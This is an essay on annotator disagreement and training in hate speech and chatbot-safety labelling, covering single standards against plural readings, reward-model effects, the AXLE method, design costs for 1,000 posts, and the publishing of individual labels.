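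arbitrariness = choices against the agreed answer / all choices where the principles agreed

The result was 28.9% for a dataset from Anthropic and 14–20% for one from Peking University. "Arbitrariness" is too strong a word for this, because the annotators weren't working from these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its crowd workers follow their own intuitions about help and harm. The principles counted as agreeing even when only one favored an answer and the other 20 were neutral. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also went against GPT-4o's agreed answers in 9.3% and 6.9% of cases.

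The argument for equal treatment still holds when the rules have gaps, since courts face gaps too. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) notes that legal systems accept discretion when judges have to justify it and others can review it. He recommends recording why one principle outweighed another. A labelling project could do this by attaching a short reason to every disputed label, so that the next similar post gets the same label.

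Two posts with the same wording may also differ in ways that matter, such as who wrote them. Many of the annotators whom Chance and colleagues recruited would treat a reclaimed slur differently depending on whether the author belonged to the group it targets. A platform that ignores this difference will handle the same words consistently but may treat different cases as if they were the same.

### Who labels and who writes the rule

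Suppose 60% of a platform's moderators would remove a certain post. If one moderator decides each case, two identical copies will get different outcomes 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A majority vote of three moderators barely helps, because the votes are often close.

| Moderators who would remove the post | Two copies treated differently, one moderator each | Two copies treated differently, majority of three |
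|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 46% |
| 95%, after training | 9.5% | 1.4% |

Training therefore makes the outcome depend much less on who receives the post, but more on who writes the guidelines. If the guidelines are wrong about the post, nearly every copy gets the wrong outcome. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to encode can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

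One argument for a single standard is that people can find and change a mistake in the guidelines more easily than a scattered set of personal thresholds. This is a good argument if the people affected have some way to change the guidelines. A platform also needs to explain why it drew the line where it did. Khurana and colleagues note that a platform trying to keep its users safe may want a broader definition of hate speech than a system that helps enforce criminal law.

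Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even under a single standard, because personal judgment never disappears completely. The project described in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tried to follow this approach. It assigned three annotators to each combination of language and country, sought people from different regions or dialect communities where possible, and had all 36 annotators apply Twitter's policy.

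### A standard that people can inspect

Written guidelines let outsiders see which belief a project has encoded, and dispute it. A high agreement score doesn't by itself show that annotators followed the guidelines, because they can also agree when a trainer has taught them answers that aren't in the guidelines or when they share an unwritten assumption. Someone who reads only the guidelines can't challenge those answers. Publishing the practice items, with their gold labels and the reasons for them, would make more of the standard visible.

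Agreement also doesn't prove that labels are valid, meaning that they measure what the project intends. Standardised testing usually requires independent examiners to give similar scores. In her 1994 essay "Can there be validity without reliability?", the education researcher Pamela Moss argued that a sound judgment could also come from knowledgeable readers who consider all of a student's work and debate what it shows. They might start from different interpretations, and the reasons they give would support the conclusion.

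In a reply, *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (1994), Mislevy said that whether there can be validity without reliability depends on what reliability means. There can be if it means only that examiners' scores correlate, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough to support the intended conclusion. Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998), in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, accept both standardisation and judgment in context, but want judgment to play a greater role than it had before.

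A project that keeps differing labels still needs evidence that they are credible, such as annotators' reasons and repeated labels. If it enforces one standard instead, agreement among annotators isn't enough, because the standard may be wrong for the project's purpose.

### What four uses of labels require

| Use | Disagreement to reduce | Disagreement to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a platform's policy | Different decisions on posts that the policy clearly covers | Disputes about gaps in the policy, and objections to the policy itself |
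| Testing a chatbot's safety | Judging the wrong part of a conversation, or overlooking a stated rule | Different views of harm where the standard is silent or vague |
| Learning people's preferences | Careless choices and overlooked factual errors | Different tastes and priorities |
| Surveying what offends whom | Inattention and misunderstood questions | Every considered answer, including disagreement within a group |

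When a platform enforces a policy, it needs one decision for each post, and its users need to be able to predict that decision. Some of the disagreement may reflect missing information. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), researchers rechecked comments that a platform's expert raters had labelled hate speech. They agreed with 90% of the labels, disagreed with 2%, and lacked the context to judge the other 8%. Unlike the researchers, the raters had seen the surrounding conversation. The researchers were also not trained in the policy, so they may have missed some mistakes. A moderator who thinks the policy is wrong should still apply it, but the platform should record the objection for its next policy review.

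A safety test also needs a fixed standard, or developers can't tell whether a new chatbot is safer than the last one. *PAM* (2025) describes tests in which three annotators used a written policy and scoring rubric to rate how well each chatbot reply complied. They first rated 20 practice examples to bring their judgments closer together. This suits a test of compliance, but it can't show whether the policy covers every harm. Some people who rated the chatbot conversations in DICES, for instance, thought changing the subject was an inadequate response to hateful remarks. If the policy doesn't specify how to rate such replies, developers could calculate the chatbot's score twice, once counting them as safe and once as unsafe.

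People can want different things from a chatbot without any of them being wrong. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a tired user who can't concentrate and asks why. One annotator may prefer an accurate list of possible causes, another a referral to a doctor, and another some reassurance. A developer can reasonably train all annotators to reject false medical claims, but training them to rank accuracy, referral and reassurance in the same order would decide for every user which matters most.

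Such training would also distort what a model learns about the strength of people's preferences. Developers commonly use people's choices to train a reward model, which scores chatbot answers. It usually assumes that:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60% of annotators prefer a reassuring answer, the formula puts its score about 0.4 points above the alternative's. If training the annotators raises that share to 95%, the gap grows to about 2.9 points. The model would then score a slight majority preference as a strong one.

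Researchers surveying what offends people should keep considered answers even if they find them mistaken or objectionable. Khurana and colleagues recommend influencing annotators as little as possible when researchers want to study the annotators' biases. But researchers still have to decide which differences interest them. For example, they might let annotators decide which groups can be targets of hate speech, while making sure that everyone judges the post and not the person who wrote it.

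Surveys also need many more people than most labelling projects use. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative set of answers takes "dozens, if not hundreds" of annotators per item. They mention a toxicity study that collected answers from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts. Few hate speech datasets are suitable for this use. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a review of such datasets, found that more than half gave no information about who the annotators were.

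### Teaching the task without teaching the answers

Trainers can explain how to use the labelling screen, which text to judge and what the question means, without telling annotators how to judge disputed posts. Any framing before people start labelling could steer their answers, as Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) warn in *Activating the Annotator*.

Trainers can therefore use only clear cases for practice, much as Goyal and colleagues did in their screening test. But a trainer may judge a case clear without noticing that others would dispute it.

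A project team can test this kind of training by comparing trained and untrained annotators on both clear and disputed posts. If the training works as intended, trained annotators will make fewer mistakes than untrained ones on the clear posts but disagree about as much on the disputed ones. The test mainly requires an untrained comparison group and time to select the posts.

Munir and colleagues tried to bring out differences before labelling began. In their method, AXLE, annotators read about a public dispute and discussed it with a language model for up to five turns. The model then used what they had said to write a short first-person account, which they could consult while labelling. The study compared 60 people who did this with 44 who didn't. Each person labelled ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harm.

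Annotators who used AXLE agreed with each other less (an alpha of 0.066, compared with 0.111), and their answers were more spread out (2.05 bits of entropy, compared with 1.88). Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and about 2.32 when answers are spread evenly over five options. In a sample of written explanations, annotators who had used AXLE also cited their own experience or knowledge of a community much more often.

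AXLE may have brought out readings that people already had, but it may also have changed them. On posts about religion, average harm ratings rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread hardly changed, so people moved together towards seeing the posts as more harmful. Nobody labelled the posts twice, so it's unclear whether the new answers were stable. The median session was also longer, at 51 minutes compared with 44, and some people disclosed painful experiences of discrimination.

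People with shared experience can also agree without being taught the expected answers. *Coming to Terms*, a book about writing assessment, describes a procedure at the University of Pittsburgh in which only teachers who had recently taught a course could decide whether to place a student in it. These teachers agreed with each other more than teachers without that experience did. A hate speech project could similarly recruit people who know a community well, but selecting annotators this way may exclude outsiders' readings.

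### Asking about the rule and the annotator's own view

A project can ask each annotator both whether a post breaks the rule and what they personally think of it. An annotator could then answer that a post is allowed but hateful, and the dataset would keep both judgments. This design suits a platform that wants to enforce its policy while learning where people object to it.

Learning to answer the rule question may change how annotators answer the question about their own view. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) provides indirect evidence. Participants judged pictures of clothes, meals and dogs, as well as online comments. One group saw no rule and said whether each item had certain features, such as a meal being high in sugar. Another group saw a rule against those features, decided whether each item broke it, and then marked the features that justified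 their decision. For 11 of the 12 features, people in the rule group were less likely to say the feature was present.

Some participants may have avoided marking a feature that contradicted the decision they had just made. The wording may also have contributed, because someone who found no violation had nothing to justify. The experiment shows that people may answer the same question differently after applying a rule. It can't show how much annotator training changes people's own views, because it involved no training and didn't ask for personal opinions.

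The safest approach is to collect people's own views before they see the guidelines. If that isn't possible, the project can randomize the order of the questions and check whether the order affects the answers. But this won't reveal a lasting effect of training, because the annotators will have learned the rule before they answer either question. Only a before-and-after comparison with an untrained group could detect that.

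Using separate groups for the two questions avoids the problem, but then nobody can tell when one person's own view differs from their answer about the rule. A platform's moderators may also be reluctant to tell their employer that they disagree with its policy. Keeping the own-view answers out of performance reviews might help.

### How many labels would 1,000 posts need?

Suppose three trained annotators judge whether each of 1,000 posts breaks a rule. That takes 3,000 labels. If the same people also give their own view of each post, the total is 6,000, but three opinions are weak evidence of what a wider population thinks. The project could instead ask 20 other people for their views on every post, or on a sample of 200.

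In *PAM*, annotators took about five minutes per item to apply a policy. The hours below are based on that figure for the rule question and assume that annotators take one minute to give their own view without explaining it.

| Design | Rule labels | Own-view labels | Total labels | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule question only | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 250 |
| Same three people answer both questions | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 300 |
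| 20 other people give their view of every post | 3,000 | 20,000 | 23,000 | 583 |
| 20 other people give their view of 200 posts | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 317 |

These times are approximate. Items in *PAM* were prompt-reply pairs, which may take longer to judge than a short post. People also take longer to give their own views if they have to explain them. In the AXLE study, people in the comparison group spent roughly three and a half minutes on each post, which included writing an explanation of at least 50 words. At that rate, the 20,000 own-view labels alone would take almost 1,200 hours.

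Twenty answers also give only a rough estimate for any one post. If 30% of the population finds a post hateful, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. With 100 people per post, the margin falls to about nine points, but 1,000 posts would then need 100,000 own-view labels.

For most projects that mainly need to enforce a rule, a sample of 200 posts seems a reasonable compromise. Half could be posts on which the trained annotators disagreed, and the other half chosen at random. The random half matters because training may have removed a reading from posts on which the annotators now all agree.

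### Judging one criterion at a time

Splitting the question of whether a post is hateful into narrower ones improved agreement in the Maltese pilot. It also shows where annotators disagree. If annotators agree that a joke is about immigrants but disagree about whether it demeans them, the team knows which part of the guidelines to discuss.

Breaking a decision into questions about features can change the result, though. When Balagopalan and colleagues counted an item as a violation if it had any prohibited feature, they found more violations than when people judged directly whether the rule was broken. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and 15–20 points for meals and dogs. Classifiers trained on the feature labels also predicted more violations than people found when judging directly.

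Small mistakes can add up when a project combines several answers. Suppose annotators wrongly say "yes" to each of three questions 5% of the time. If one "yes" is enough to make a post a violation, they will wrongly flag about 14% of harmless posts (1 − 0.95³). If a violation requires three "yes" answers and annotators wrongly say "no" to each question 5% of the time, they will miss about 14% of violations.

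The effect may be smaller for hate speech than for meals or dogs. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, only 3.5% of online comments got significantly different results from the two methods, and chance could account for a share that small. To check, a project can ask some annotators for a direct verdict on a sample of posts and compare it with the combined answers. With three criteria and three annotators per post, labeling 1,000 posts by criterion would take 9,000 labels instead of 3,000. Labeling by criterion also loses readings that don't match any criterion.

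### Discussing disagreements and writing the guidelines together

Annotators can label posts independently and then discuss the ones they disagree about. The independent labels show what each annotator thought before the discussion. For *RuleSafe-VL*, annotators labelled a shared set of pilot cases on their own, then worked with an adjudicator to review their disagreements and clarify the boundaries between labels.

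The early labels are useful only if the project keeps them. For *ALTO* (2026), a dataset of online abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, the researchers met annotators after each of the first two batches. The discussions revealed weak guidelines and different interpretations. The team revised the guidelines, had annotators relabel the earlier posts, and kept only the latest labels. That made the dataset consistent but removed the record of how people had read the posts before the discussion, which the team could have saved with almost no extra effort.

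A project can also ask annotators why they changed a label, since otherwise nobody can tell how much of the new agreement came from persuasion. The main drawback is the time spent in meetings, and confident or senior people may have too much influence.

Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026), in *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, found that people may still see disagreement as a problem after an exercise meant to show its value. Students labelled how much hair was visible in pictures of skin, then compared their answers. Most of the 43 who completed a survey recognised that personal interpretation affected the labels, but many still wanted clearer guidelines to reduce disagreement. They may have been right, since "some" and "a lot" of hair could simply need clearer definitions.

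Annotators can also help write the guidelines. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025), six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, labelled language about autistic people. After each round they discussed their disagreements and suggested changes to the labels. Agreement rose from −0.3 in the first round, which is worse than chance, to a moderate level. They labelled new sentences each time, so the rise didn't come from remembering earlier answers, though practice and easier sentences may have contributed.

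The annotators' own choices removed some distinctions. They began with separate labels for implicit and explicit abuse, and later tried separating abuse of autistic people from abuse of disabled people in general. In the final session they preferred to choose between only "anti-autistic" and "not anti-autistic", and decided to label sentences that needed more context "not anti-autistic". Someone who later used labels collected this way couldn't tell a harmless sentence from one that needed more context.

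Annotators also felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" when they worked in a group, and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. Participation gives annotators more influence over the standard but doesn't guarantee that it will keep their different readings. A team can reduce this risk by collecting private answers before each meeting and letting annotators record dissent from the final guidelines. Six people also can't represent everyone affected by the labels, so another group should review the guidelines before the project adopts them.

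### Repeating posts and publishing each person's answers

Having annotators label some posts again after a delay helps separate stable readings from slips, as the retest calculation showed. If three annotators relabel 100 of the 1,000 posts, the project needs 300 extra labels for one question or 600 for two. The delay should be long enough for people to forget their first answers, but the longer it is, the more likely they are to have changed their minds. Repeats can't reveal a misunderstanding that an annotator has both times, so the team should ask for reasons when an annotator consistently differs from the others.

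A project can preserve the different readings it collects by publishing each annotator's labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing these labels anonymously and letting users decide whether and how to combine them. They also want projects to explain how they recruited annotators and assigned posts, and to include demographic information where they can do so responsibly.

Individual labels can show where annotators' thresholds differ. Muhumuza and colleagues used those in HateXplain to find that 42.6% of disagreement was between "hate speech" and "offensive". This is consistent with many annotators seeing something wrong with the same posts but having different thresholds for hate. A researcher with only the majority labels couldn't have found this pattern.

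Publishing the labels adds little to the cost of labelling, but it can put annotators at risk. In a project with only three people for each language and country, age and gender may be enough to identify someone. Researchers can publish broader categories or give sensitive details only to approved users. They should also say whether each label was made before or after training.
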